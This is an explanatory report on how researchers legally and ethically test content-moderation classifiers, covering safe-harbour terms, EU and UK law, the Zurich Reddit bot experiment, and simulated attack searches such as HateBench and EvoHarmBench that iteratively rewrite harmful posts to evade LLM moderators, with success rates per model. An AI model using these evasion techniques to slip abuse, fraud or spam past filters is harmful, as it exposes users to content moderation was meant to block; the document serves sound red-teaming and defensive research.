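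**HackerOne's AI safe harbour** is an attempt to fill that gap. It is standard wording, introduced in January 2026, that organisations can adopt for research on their AI systems (HackerOne, 2026). An organisation that adopts it agrees not to take legal action over good-faith research, gives researchers a limited exemption from restrictive terms, and supports them if a third party makes a claim. According to HackerOne's guidance, the wording covers probing a model's behaviour, bypassing its safeguards and testing its robustness. A platform that applied the wording to its moderation classifier could therefore authorise the kind of test that a traditional bounty might exclude.

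Under HackerOne's guidance, an organisation also shouldn't decide by itself that research was in bad faith, and it can't withdraw the protection retroactively. If the organisation and the researcher disagree, they should look to common research practice. The commitments cover legal action and terms of service, but HackerOne's description doesn't include a promise to leave test accounts open.

Adopting the safe harbour doesn't change which systems a programme covers, and an organisation can authorise tests only on systems that it owns or controls. Suppose a gardening forum adopts the safe harbour and sends every post to OpenAI's omni-moderation. The forum can let a researcher post disguised advertisements, but it can't waive OpenAI's terms for OpenAI's service. OpenAI's consent, in turn, wouldn't allow the researcher to fill the forum with those advertisements.

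HackerOne sells the programmes through which organisations adopt the safe harbour, so it has a commercial interest in promoting the idea. Its announcement names Anthropic and Uber among its customers but doesn't identify any organisation that had adopted the new wording.

### What the Digital Services Act allows

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers and auditors some access that doesn't depend on a platform's goodwill. The duty to provide this access applies to very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU.

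Under Article 40, researchers can apply to a national regulator for data that a platform doesn't publish. Their project must help people understand systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, or assess what the platform does to reduce them. They must also belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request for the data.

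If a regulator approved access to records of removed posts, researchers could study the disguises that platforms catch, which the OASIS collection left out. The records would include only disguises that users had already tried, and Article 40 doesn't entitle a researcher to submit new ones.

Article 40 also requires very large services to give qualifying researchers access to data that is already public. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing this access. The Commission objected that X's terms stopped eligible researchers from collecting public data independently. EU law can therefore limit a platform's power to use its terms to forbid observation, but this limit doesn't give researchers a right to open false accounts or publish test posts.

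Article 37 requires the same services to undergo an independent audit at least once a year at their own expense. The auditor checks whether the service meets its duties under the Act, and the service must provide the necessary data and cooperation. The Commission's audit rules allow auditors to run tests, including tests of algorithmic systems, so an auditor could send altered items to a moderation classifier if this helped to assess compliance.

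But the Act doesn't require every audit to include a test of deliberate evasion. It also gives the auditor the right of access, so an outside researcher with a promising test would have to persuade the auditor to use it. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, which could discourage a demanding test even though the Act sets conditions for the auditor's independence.

### Altered posts from test accounts

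Suppose a university researcher wants to test whether a large social network recognises disguised insults. She plans to open 20 accounts under invented names and use a program to post 400 altered messages. She hasn't asked the network for permission, and its terms forbid false identities and automated posting.

In the United States, the plan probably isn't a crime under the CFAA, because she would use accounts the network let her create and wouldn't enter any restricted area. The Justice Department's policy also discourages charges based only on false names or breaches of the terms of service. Her position would worsen if she carried on after the network sent her a clear letter telling her to stop, or if she kept opening new accounts after it banned her. She would have less legal protection in the UK, because *Van Buren* doesn't apply there and the promised defence may be narrow.

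The contract is a bigger problem, because she would break at least two of its terms. Her good intentions might persuade the network not to sue, but she would still be in breach. The network could also close all 20 accounts, and perhaps her personal one, without going to court.

Closing the accounts would also damage the results. If the network removed 150 posts when it suspended eight accounts for automated behaviour, she couldn't tell how many of those posts the classifier had recognised as insults. Unlike Shukla and colleagues on Twitch, she would have no record of the filter's own decisions.

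Her best first step is to ask the network for written permission. The request should identify the accounts, the number and kind of posts, and the dates. She should ask the network to waive the two conflicting terms, restore any accounts it suspends, and tell her afterwards which stage of moderation removed each post. Approval from her university's ethics board would be worth having, but it wouldn't bind the network.

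If the network refuses, she can check whether its bug bounty or safe harbour covers moderation failures. If it doesn't, she could apply for data under Article 40, provided the network is large enough and her project meets the conditions. That would let her study how the network handled disguised insults in the past, but not how it would handle her 400. She could test those on a moderation API whose terms allow it, or on a public model run on her own computer. Longpre and colleagues note that researchers favour downloadable models partly because no company can close their accounts for testing them.

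If the network agrees, she will have permission from the only organisation that can waive its terms and leave her accounts open. But the network can't authorise her to use material that is illegal to hold, and it can't consent for the people who might read her insults.

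## What harm can a live test do, and how is it limited?

A live test can upset people who see it, humiliate people it depicts and take up the time of reviewers who don't know it is a test. Publishing the results can also teach others how to evade the same filter. Testers can reduce each of these harms, but most safeguards also limit what the test can measure.

### Users who see the test posts

If a test on an open platform finds a weakness, ordinary users may see the material that moderation was meant to keep from them. For example, an insult disguised to get past a filter can still offend the people who read it.

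A live test is safest when only the testers see it. Shukla and colleagues used closed Twitch channels, where only they saw the hateful comments, and all of them had agreed to view such material. Many services may not support a test like this, since only Twitch and Reddit, among the platforms they surveyed, offered both a closed audience and adjustable moderation tools.

Isolation also meant that no viewers could report the messages. It may not have protected everyone, because the researchers had no obvious way to know whether Twitch employees read any messages before the company banned the accounts.

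Testers can also protect users by withdrawing material before publication, as Global Witness did with its ads, but the test then doesn't cover any later checks. This method doesn't work for ordinary posts, which usually go live before any review. A tester who deletes such a post quickly gives users little time to report it and moderators little time to review it.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

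Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The users didn't know they were part of an experiment. The researchers were studying whether AI could change people's minds, not testing moderation, but the experiment raised the same problem of consent. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the bots made more than a thousand comments. Some bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

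Willison notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers read each comment before posting it to keep out harmful content. This review could catch an abusive comment, but it didn't give users a chance to refuse to take part.

Ho (2025) reported in The Washington Post that a university spokeswoman confirmed a faculty ethics committee had reviewed the wider project, which included a study of chatbots in online forums. But the forum's moderators said the researchers had departed from the approved plan. According to Notebookcheck, the moderators accused the team of switching to personalised arguments based on each user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, as inferred from past posts. If the moderators are right, the committee hadn't approved the most intrusive part of the experiment.

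The researchers said the benefits outweighed the risks. The moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation", and Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. Reddit banned the accounts. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the moderators also complained to the university and pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on its users.

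The bioethicist Samia Hurst told the Swiss research magazine Horizons that study participants provide a service, so researchers have to inform them of even low risks (*The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, 2025). *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, by Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, also calls the Zurich experiment unethical but, as its title suggests, doesn't object to every experiment on a live platform.

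Unlike a study of persuasion, a test of a moderation classifier doesn't need an audience, because the classifier labels a post whether or not anybody reads it. Testers need unsuspecting readers only if they want to measure what users do, such as how often they report a disguised insult.

### People whom the content depicts or targets

A sexual or defamatory picture can hurt the person it shows even if few people see it. Qiwei and colleagues avoided this harm in their test on X by generating nude pictures of women who don't exist. Invented people work well for testing how a service responds to a nude image, but not when the service asks the victim to prove her identity.

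Testers who reuse real posts can remove personal details. For EvoHarmBench, Jian and colleagues used a program to replace names, phone numbers, email addresses, account names and links with placeholders. They also deleted dates, locations and post numbers, and annotators checked a random 10% of the texts for anything the program had missed. Removing these details may have changed the test. Some of the posts are advertisements that direct people to contacts outside the platform, and a classifier might have recognised them by a phone number or link.

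The people who wrote the posts hadn't agreed to take part. Jian and colleagues argue that they didn't need individual consent because the platforms' terms allow the use of posts for safety research. Accepting those terms is a much weaker form of consent than the informed consent Hurst describes, although reusing anonymised posts poses less risk to the writers than deceiving them would.

### Reviewers and annotators

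Platform reviewers may have to read test posts without knowing they are tests. Suppose the network permits the university researcher to test her 400 altered posts, and every post reaches human review. If each takes a minute, her test uses almost seven hours that reviewers could have spent on real reports.

A tester could ask the social network to warn its reviewers, but they might then look harder for disguises and make the system seem more robust than it is. The tester could also send fewer posts, but this makes the result less precise. If about half the posts get past moderation, cutting the sample from 400 to 100 increases the margin of error from about 5 percentage points to about 10.

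Annotators, unlike reviewers, can agree to the work in advance. Jian and colleagues hired five professional moderators with at least a year's experience, told them the purpose of the research and warned them about the offensive content. They could withdraw without penalty. Two of them labelled each text and a third checked it, so the 5,002 texts required about 15,000 readings, or 3,000 per person if they shared the work equally.

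The researchers paid annotators about 2.45 yuan per text, or roughly 240 yuan a day, which they say is above the local median for similar jobs. Paying per text gives them a reason to keep reading when they might need a break. The ethics statement doesn't mention a daily limit or psychological support.

Using a model to judge altered texts spares people from reading most of them but makes the results less certain. Jian and colleagues had people check a sample of rewrites that had passed moderation. When the model labelled a rewrite as still harmful, people agreed 83.8% of the time, so about one in six of those apparent successes was doubtful. The researchers still treat their success rates as a lower bound, because most of the disagreements were over harmful texts that the model had missed.

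### Why child sexual abuse material is different

All of these safeguards apply only to material that testers may lawfully hold. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tested four AI chatbots for the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University. They covered six of the seven kinds of harm in a Canadian online safety bill but excluded child sexual abuse material "due to its legal status". Their 420 attacks therefore do not measure how well the chatbots' safeguards work for that category.

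In the UK, creating, possessing or distributing child sexual abuse images is illegal even if AI made them, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026), so a tester can't avoid the law by generating new ones. AI-made images often show real children, including existing victims, and offenders use them for grooming and blackmail. British law treats an image that appears to be a photograph as a "pseudo-photograph", and a separate offence can cover images that are obviously artificial, as Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains.

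Knowingly possessing sexual abuse images of real children is a federal crime in the United States, and a research purpose isn't in itself a defence. The law on wholly artificial images is less settled.

### Authorised testing in the UK

The British government has taken a power to let approved people test technology for illegal material. According to its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), it did so because companies were "legally blocked" from checking whether AI models could produce such material, or faced serious legal risk if they tried. Developers therefore couldn't find out when their safeguards failed.

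Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it doesn't protect testers by itself. A Secretary of State must first make regulations that create a defence, and Parliament must approve them in draft. The tester then needs an individual authorisation, which may come with conditions and a fee. The regulations can also make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine.

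Even with regulations in place, the power may not help someone testing a moderation classifier. The Act refers to tests of whether technology can create illegal material or help to create it, and a classifier only detects it. A company testing the filter on its own image generator would have a better case, because the test would check whether the product could still make illegal images.

This gap could soon matter more. Ofcom plans to require certain services to use automated tools that identify previously unknown child sexual abuse material, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*. The duties should start in early 2027, subject to parliamentary approval. Services would then rely on tools that outside researchers had no clear legal way to test against altered images.

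One solution might be for researchers to write the test program and have a body with lawful access to the images run it and return only the totals. Britain already has a national database with millions of such files from police investigations. The body running the test would need legal authority to alter the images as well as hold them, and other researchers would have to trust its counts.

### What a lawful substitute can show

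Operators can use harmless pictures to test some defences against child sexual abuse material. One such defence is hash matching, in which a service compares digital fingerprints of uploads with those of known illegal images. An operator could add the fingerprint of a photograph of a turnip to a test copy of the database, then upload altered versions of the photograph. This would show which changes prevent a match, and whether a match leads to the right block and account penalty.

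The turnip can't show whether a classifier would recognise an abuse image that isn't in the database. Lawful adult pornography is a closer substitute, and it could reveal that a classifier has trouble with blurred or inverted pictures in general. But it can't provide a reliable success rate for the illegal category, because rates vary so much between kinds of content. Alecci and colleagues found this with images, and Jian and colleagues found it with text, where the success rate against GPT-5.5 was 46.8% for abusive content and 97.7% for gambling and fraud.

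A service may also use a different model for child sexual abuse material, or block it at a lower score, so the real success rate could be higher or lower than a test with adult images suggests.

Making the substitute more realistic can make it illegal. From 6 November 2026, it is an offence in the UK to possess certain pornographic images of people who are pretending to be under 16, with a maximum sentence of three years, according to PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026). Other new offences cover pornographic images of strangulation and of sex between relatives. The law firm notes that they apply regardless of when the image was obtained, so an old research collection may now contain illegal material. A researcher charged with possessing it could argue that they had a legitimate reason to keep it, but they would have to prove that reason.

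### Publishing a method that others can copy

Shukla and colleagues released their code and data publicly. They accepted that Twitch users might copy the disguises, but argued that these were already well documented and that anyone determined to spread hatred probably knew them. That argument is reasonable for extra spaces and punctuation, but it would be much weaker for a new kind of attack or for thousands of texts that an evader could post unchanged.

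Jian and colleagues chose a controlled release, in which researchers must agree to use EvoHarmBench only for defence. It isn't clear what those researchers will get. Jian and colleagues promise the full data and code in the abstract, but their ethics statement first limits the release to the evaluation framework, without the raw samples, and later describes a release that includes anonymised evasive texts.

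Withholding the texts but sharing the framework might do little to prevent misuse. An operator can learn to block a fixed set of texts, but someone with the framework can generate new evasions after each repair. Access terms won't stop an applicant who lies about their purpose, and strict vetting could exclude honest researchers who want to check the results.

Delaying the release of findings, for example by the 90 days that Longpre and colleagues suggest, gives the operator time to fix a weakness before others learn of it. Users remain exposed during that time if evaders have already discovered the weakness, and the delay achieves nothing if the operator doesn't act.

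Researchers can also publish the kinds of alteration and their success rates but withhold the altered items. This gives evaders less to copy, but readers then can't check whether the items kept their harmful meaning, which is often the main question about a high success rate.

### Can a test on bystanders be justified?

The best argument for exposing people to test content is that some failures would otherwise remain hidden. Steel and colleagues argue that companies quickly notice when a chatbot refuses too much, because users leave. When a chatbot harms someone, "often no one else learns of it at all". Similarly, a platform may never learn that a disguised post passed its filter if nobody reports it. Testers who post known violations could count such failures, which don't appear in a platform's record of removals.

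But the people who see the posts haven't agreed to that risk, and the operator can't agree for them. They may also get nothing in return, since the operator might ignore the results. The argument for exposing them is therefore convincing only if no less harmful test could answer the question.

Testers can usually avoid exposing people to harmful posts without their consent. They can test a classifier in isolated channels, and they can study how a platform handles reports by reporting violations that are already online, as the Anti-Defamation League did on Instagram. To find out how often people notice disguised posts, researchers could recruit volunteers who agree to see some offensive material without knowing when it will appear. Volunteers would probably be more alert than ordinary users, so they would report more of these posts than ordinary users would.

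Operators can also check a random sample of the posts already on the service, which can reveal unreported evasions without adding any harmful posts. But sampling can't measure how the service would handle a disguise that users haven't tried yet, and outside researchers rarely have the access it requires.

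## How does a simulated attack search work?

A simulated attack search looks for disguises that users may not have tried yet, without posting anything on a live service. It attacks a substitute for the service's moderation system, and how far the results apply to the live service depends largely on that substitute.

### The parts of a search

Suppose the kite club wants to know how easily turnip advertisements could get past its forum's filter. Its tester starts with 100 advertisements that members have posted (the violating examples) and a copy of the filter on a laptop (the stand-in target). One component of the search program generates altered versions of each advertisement. The stand-in passes or blocks them, and a judge of intent preservation checks whether a reader would still know that turnips are for sale. An acceptance rule determines which versions the program keeps and builds on.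 The program repeats these steps until it has used up its query budget, the number of times it may query the stand-in.

*TextAttack* (2020), a toolkit for attacking language models, builds each attack from four components: a goal, constraints on what counts as a valid change, a way of transforming the text, and a search method that selects promising candidates. Changing any of these can change the measured success rate.

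If a search starts from texts that the target would have passed anyway, its success rate will be inflated. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ran five attack programs on 120 hateful texts written by language models. The targets were Perspective, OpenAI's older text-moderation service and an open model called TweetHate, and the sample was meant to include only texts that all three flagged. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work and found that OpenAI's service had passed six of the 120 texts before any alteration, because *HateBench* had used one threshold to select the texts and a higher one to count successes. Success rates were about six percentage points lower on a new sample, although chance may explain part of the drop because each sample had only 120 texts.

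The judge matters even more. The table shows four of the attacks on Perspective. A text counts as equally hateful if it is still hateful and still about the same group. The last column is a rough estimate based on the two columns before it.

| Kind of alteration | Queries per text | Passed | Equally hateful | Passed and equally hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | 126 | 78.2% | 76.0% | about 59% |
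| Synonyms (TextFooler) | 329 | 96.6% | 73.3% | about 71% |
| Synonyms, but names of groups unchanged | 450 | 85.2% | 95.4% | about 81% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 19 | 82.4% | 34.8% | about 29% |

The 450 figure comes from Becker and colleagues, and the other figures come from Shen and colleagues, who had people check about 30 texts per attack. Paraphrasing was the worst of the four attacks after that check, because it often removed the hatred or changed its target. Without the check, it looks better than misspelling and far more efficient. The most useful attack was the version of TextFooler that couldn't alter the names of groups, even though it passed less often than ordinary TextFooler.

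A search also has to fit its query budget. Becker and colleagues kept to 60 requests a minute on Perspective, similar to the free allowance. At that rate, TextFooler took over five minutes per text, so 1,000 texts would take nearly four days. A stand-in model run on the tester's own computer has no request limit.

### What can stand in for the service?

An operator can attack a copy of its own classifier. Outsiders have to use a substitute, and there are three main kinds.

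**An open model** is the easiest to obtain. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two safety classifiers that anyone can download, run and modify. They take a written policy along with the content, so a tester can give them a platform's published rules.

But a company's open model can differ from the one it uses itself. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the larger open model scored 46.3% on accuracy across multiple policies, and OpenAI's internal safety model scored 52.2%. The open model did slightly better on an older moderation dataset, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Even equal scores wouldn't make one model a reliable substitute for the other, because they can make mistakes on different posts.

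**An imitation model** learns from the service's own verdicts. Shen and colleagues trained one for each of their three targets, using about 5,800 texts labelled with the target's verdicts. Training adjusts the imitation to reduce its average error:

*error = average of (imitation's score − target's verdict)²*

On texts they were not trained on, the imitations gave the same verdict as their targets 93.3% to 95.5% of the time. The researchers then ran TextFooler against the imitations, which took about 200 to 360 queries per text, and sent only the finished version to the target. Between 95.6% and 100% of the altered texts passed the imitation, but only 20.8% to 49.6% passed the target. Becker and colleagues found similar results in 2026, when the OpenAI system they targeted was the newer omni-moderation.

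An imitation can agree with its target on 95% of unaltered texts and still poorly predict which altered texts will evade the target. The search looks for texts that the imitation gets wrong, and the target may get many of those right.

Training the imitation on more texts makes the attack more successful, but the gains shrink. With 100 training texts, 23.3% of the altered texts passed TweetHate. This rose to 47.1% with 4,000 texts and 49.6% with the full training set. Using an imitation reduces the number of queries to the real service during the attack, but the tester first needs permission to send that service thousands of texts.

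**A prompted general model** is a large language model that receives the moderation rules as written instructions. It needs no training, and a tester can change the rules by editing a sentence. But *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) warns that these models are sensitive to how a prompt is structured and formatted, so two testers who write the same rules differently may find different weaknesses. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) concludes that such prompts aren't stable enough on their own to guarantee the promised moderation.

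This kind of stand-in is most realistic when the platform also moderates with a general model, which Jian and colleagues say is increasingly common. Even then, an outsider is unlikely to know the platform's exact prompt.

### How EvoHarmBench groups its texts

For EvoHarmBench, Jian and colleagues at Alibaba and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences used prompted general models as stand-ins for moderation systems. They started with the 5,002 Chinese texts that platforms had missed and users had reported. A language model had filtered the collection to keep only texts that showed signs of deliberate disguise. Annotators recorded each text's type of violation, plain meaning and method of disguise.

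The collection has about 1,000 texts in each of five categories: pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, and "traffic diversion" (advertising that directs people to contacts outside the platform). Within each category, a program grouped texts with similar meanings. This produced 47 groups, which the researchers divided into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 texts.

The 229 clusters are less varied than one might expect from their number. For instance, the 42 clusters of abuse come from only three of the original groups. The size limit stops a few common patterns from dominating the test, but because of it the collection no longer reflects how often each pattern occurs.

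### One strategy for each cluster

TextFooler looks for a separate set of changes for every text. EvoHarmBench instead refines one written strategy for each cluster, because evaders on real platforms reuse methods that work. Each search starts with a general instruction to disguise the text, then repeats these steps for 12 rounds:

1. A rewriting model applies the current strategy to every text in the cluster.
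2. The moderation model under test passes or blocks each rewrite and gives a short reason.
3. A comparison model rates how well a reader could still recover the harmful meaning, from 1 to 5.
4. A reflection model uses the verdicts, reasons and ratings to diagnose what went wrong, such as too many blocked texts or too much lost meaning, and proposes a new strategy.
5. The program tries the new strategy on the same texts and keeps it only if the cluster's score rises.

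The reflection step comes from *GEPA* (2025), a method for improving the instructions given to a language model. On six tasks, GEPA outperformed a reinforcement learning method by 6% on average, with up to 35 times fewer trials. Its advantage is that a written account of a failure can reveal the cause, which a score alone does not.

The simulated attacker also receives the moderation model's reasons, so it has more information than most real attackers. A user whose post is removed may learn which rule it broke, but probably not which words triggered the removal.

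Testing the first strategy and 12 replacements takes about 13 verdicts per text, far fewer than the hundreds that TextFooler needs. But an average cluster has about 22 texts, so the search can use around 280 verdicts to develop each strategy. A single user would have to submit many posts to learn as much, though a group that shared its results could do so more easily.

### How the score works

For a strategy *s* and a cluster of *n* texts, the score is the average of evasion multiplied by intent preservation:

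*Score(s) = (1/n) × Σ b(x) × c(x)*

Here *b(x)* is 1 if the rewritten version of text *x* passes moderation and 0 if it doesn't. *c(x)* is the comparison model's rating, converted to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. A rewrite contributes nothing if the moderation model blocks it or if it has lost the original text's meaning.

In this invented example, the search has a cluster of four turnip advertisements and compares its current strategy with a new one.

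| Advertisement | Current strategy | *b × c* | New strategy | *b × c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passed, rated 3 | 0.5 | Passed, rated 5 | 1 |
| B | Passed, rated 3 | 0.5 | Passed, rated 5 | 1 |
| C | Passed, rated 3 | 0.5 | Blocked, rated 5 | 0 |
| D | Passed, rated 1 | 0 | Blocked, rated 5 | 0 |
| Score | | 0.375 | | 0.5 |

The program accepts the new strategy because 0.5 is higher than 0.375, even though fewer advertisements pass. The results published by Jian and colleagues use a different measure from the one the search is designed to raise. Their success rate counts every rewrite that passes with a *c(x)* of at least 0.5 (a rating of 3 or more). By that measure, the current strategy succeeds on three of the four advertisements and the new one on only two.

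### What the search found

The table gives the share of texts that each model missed before the search, followed by the success rate after 12 rounds.

| Model | Missed before the search | After 12 rounds | Lowest category | Highest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | Abuse, 46.8% | Gambling and fraud, 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | Abuse, 57.4% | Pornography, 85.2% |
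| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | Abuse, 48.3% | Pornography, 94.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | Abuse, 62.2% | Pornography, 93.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | Abuse, 73.1% | Gambling and fraud, 97.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | Abuse, 71.1% | Pornography, 96.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | Abuse, 78.6% | Pornography, 98.5% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | Abuse, 62.5% | Pornography, 91.7% |

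The 38.4% is the miss rate for texts that users had already disguised and got past a platform, not for plain language. The search must have succeeded on at least 68% of the texts that the models originally caught, even if every text they missed at first still passed after 12 rounds.

The models had fairly lenient instructions to avoid harming ordinary users' experience and to pass a text when the evidence was insufficient. Jian and colleagues argue that leniency can't explain the rise from 38.4% to 80.3%, because the instructions were the same before and after. That rules out leniency as the whole explanation, but it could still have made the search easier, since a rewrite only had to make the evidence unclear for the model to pass it. A platform with stricter instructions might have a smaller rise, but it would probably also block more texts wrongly.

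The choice of stand-in also affected the result. Six smaller open models, three of them with extra training on moderation data, averaged 91.2%. A tester who used one of these in place of a service running GPT-5.5 or Gemini would probably overestimate how easy the service is to evade.

Random variation in the rewriting seems to have had little effect on the totals. When the researchers repeated the search three times on 20 clusters with three of the smaller models, the standard deviation was less than one percentage point. It is less certain that the strategies work on new material, because the success rates come from the same texts that the search used to refine them.

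### What a search adds to a fixed test

Before the search, the seven models caught every text in two clusters, one promoting gambling platforms and the other diverting people through social media. A fixed test would have given the models a perfect score, but after 12 rounds of search, the average attack success rates were 85.7% and 94.2%. These clusters were among the ten most vulnerable, so they aren't typical.

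The search also finds weaknesses that an evader could reuse. In 139 of the 229 clusters, the average success rate was above 80%, so one strategy per model was usually enough to disguise most of a cluster. An operator can read the strategy to see what kind of change its system fails to handle, instead of working that out from hundreds of altered texts. However, some of these weaknesses overlap. Four of the ten most vulnerable clusters contain health supplement reviews and appear to come from the same original group.

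Unlike a fixed test, which gives one failure rate, a search measures how failure grows with repeated attempts. The attack success rate rose quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off. Some increase was likely because the program never accepts a lower score, so the speed of the rise is more informative than its direction. The levelling off doesn't necessarily mean that the remaining texts are safe, because the rewriting model may have stopped producing useful changes, and a stronger model might find more rewrites that succeed.

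This curve doesn't directly show how many blocked posts an operator should allow before suspending an account, because a round isn't one attempt by one user. By the end of the third round, the search has received nearly 90 verdicts on an average cluster, and many real accounts would be suspended before receiving that many.

The search can't estimate how common evasion is, because its texts had all got past a platform and been reported, and the researchers chose roughly equal numbers from each category. An 80.3% success rate doesn't mean that 80.3% of harmful posts, or even of disguised ones, get through on a real service.

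EvoHarmBench also doesn't measure wrongful blocking, as Jian and colleagues acknowledge. An operator using the benchmark to choose between models would therefore need to run the same rewriting strategies on harmless posts too.

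## Can a whole platform be simulated?

A search against a stand-in classifier leaves out user reports, human review and account penalties. Meta includes those stages by simulating only the users and running them on its real software. Researchers without access to a platform's software must also simulate the platform, usually as a network of simulated users who post and share. Such simulations can test parts of the system that a classifier test misses, but none of the studies below measured how well moderation withstands disguised content.

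### Bots on Facebook's own software

In 2020 Facebook (now Meta) described a simulation named WW, a smaller version of the World Wide Web (WWW). *WES* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes each simulated user, or bot, as a test account that a program controls. When one bot messages another, the message passes through the same back-end code as a real one. The bots call this code directly, without using the screens and buttons that people see, so the simulation can miss problems with the app itself.

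Facebook keeps the bots away from real users with its privacy controls and a layer of software that limits what each bot can see and do. Engineers can also use this layer to test a new restriction, such as a limit on how often users can act, without changing the platform's code. Facebook also has to keep the bots' activity out of its ordinary usage statistics and prevent the bots from overloading the live service.

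This arrangement avoids two problems with live tests. No bystander sees the test posts, and other bots can report them, which nobody could do in the closed Twitch channels that Shukla and colleagues used. But bots report posts because they are programmed to, so their reports can't show how often people would notice a disguised insult. Ahlgren and colleagues distinguish platform realism from end-user realism. WW has platform realism because it runs on real code, but its designers have to build in end-user realism.

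Some of the bots imitate people who break the rules. For example, a program trains a "scammer" bot by rewarding it for finding suitable victims, while a search looks for platform changes that would make victims harder to find. Such changes can work even if no classifier recognises the scammer. Meta AI's *A Facebook-scale simulator to detect harmful behaviors* (2020) describes another bot, which tries to buy guns or drugs.

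Ahlgren and colleagues also hoped that bots would discover new ways to post forbidden content undetected. This would be a simulated search for attacks on the real moderation pipeline. They don't report any success rates, and Meta AI described the whole project as being at a "research-only stage" in July 2020. A 2022 talk at the software engineering conference ICSE described WW as a working twin of Meta's platforms, including Instagram.

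### Checking a simulation with no right answer

Facebook wanted many bots to interact because some faults appear only when users interact. By its own analysis, such faults made up as many as 25% of the most damaging bugs on the live service. But nobody can work out in advance exactly what a crowd of bots should do, so an ordinary test has no correct answer to check against.

Facebook's test system, MIA, uses metamorphic tests, which compare two runs that should agree, so engineers can test a simulation without knowing its correct result. For example, nobody knows how many messages a thousand bots should send in a simulated day, but the total shouldn't halve after an engineer tidies up unrelated code. Harman, Ahlgren and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Web Enabled Simulation at Scale Using Metamorphic Testing*, report that MIA had over 40 such tests and could return useful results within 20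 minutes of a proposed code change.

About half of the tests were flaky when they ran online, meaning they could pass on one run and fail on the next without a relevant code change. None were flaky in an offline version of the simulation. Flakiness matters because engineers who see frequent false alarms will stop investigating them.

### How ALPACAS turns a user's report into a test

Meta uses MIA to test moderation in two ways. Proactive tests check whether automated systems, such as classifiers, catch a violation on their own. Reactive tests check what happens after a user reports one. Engineers used to write all of these tests by hand. In 2022 Meta introduced ALPACAS, a tool that generates reactive tests from records of real reports. *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference* (Tuli, Bojarczuk and colleagues, 2023) describes the tool.

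Each record contains a date, the type of content, the reasons the user gave for reporting it, the reviewer's decision, and the action that followed. In one of the tests, the record concerns a live video that a user reported for unauthorised sales. ALPACAS replays it as follows:

1. One bot posts a live video.
2. A second bot reports it for unauthorised sales.
3. The test checks that the report has created a job for a reviewer.
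4. A third bot plays the reviewer and enters the recorded decision, "delete".
5. The test checks that the platform has deleted the video.

The test passes only if both checks succeed:

*pass = (review job exists) and (actions taken = actions in the record)*

This template fit about 80% of the cases on the platform in July 2022. The rest needed more than one call to the review system.

Meta had over 3 million records, far too many to replay, so ALPACAS favoured the kinds of violation and content it had tested least that day. It also favoured records in which the platform acted differently from the day before in an otherwise identical case, since a bug might have caused the difference. It ran the resulting tests repeatedly and kept the ones that nearly always passed.

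| Stage | Condition for entry | Tests | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Selected from the records | 2,464 | 30.7% |
| Staging | Over 10 runs, more than 90% passed | 42 | 99.71% |
| Deployment | Over 50 runs, more than 95% passed | 39 | 99.84% |

These results come from the tool's first three months, June to August 2022. The 99.84% pass rate means that false alarms are rare. It doesn't measure how often Meta's enforcement works, because ALPACAS chose the 39 tests for their high pass rates. If the failures were independent, running all 39 tests once would produce at least one failure only about 6% of the time, so several failures would give an engineer good reason to investigate.

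Tuli and colleagues also report that ALPACAS raised average coverage from 3.5% to 24.1%, where coverage is the share of violation types in Meta's records that the tests exercised on a given day. Coverage of combinations of violation type and content type rose from 0.6% to 5.4%. These figures describe the pool of candidate tests, and most runs of those tests failed. The 39 final tests probably cover less, because they concentrate on the kinds of content and violation that passed most reliably. The figures also exclude Meta's other tools for testing moderation.

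### Testing enforcement is not testing a classifier

Suppose the kite club builds a small version of ALPACAS for its forum. One bot posts a turnip advertisement, another reports it, a third enters "delete", and the test checks that the post disappears. A volunteer then updates the forum's software, and the delete command stops working. The test fails, and the club learns that its moderators' decisions no longer have an effect. A test of the classifier would have missed this, because the classifier still recognises turnip advertisements.

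If the first bot disguises the advertisement so well that neither the filter nor a human moderator would recognise it, the second bot still reports it and the third still enters "delete", because their instructions haven't changed. The post disappears and the test passes, as it would whatever the first bot had posted.

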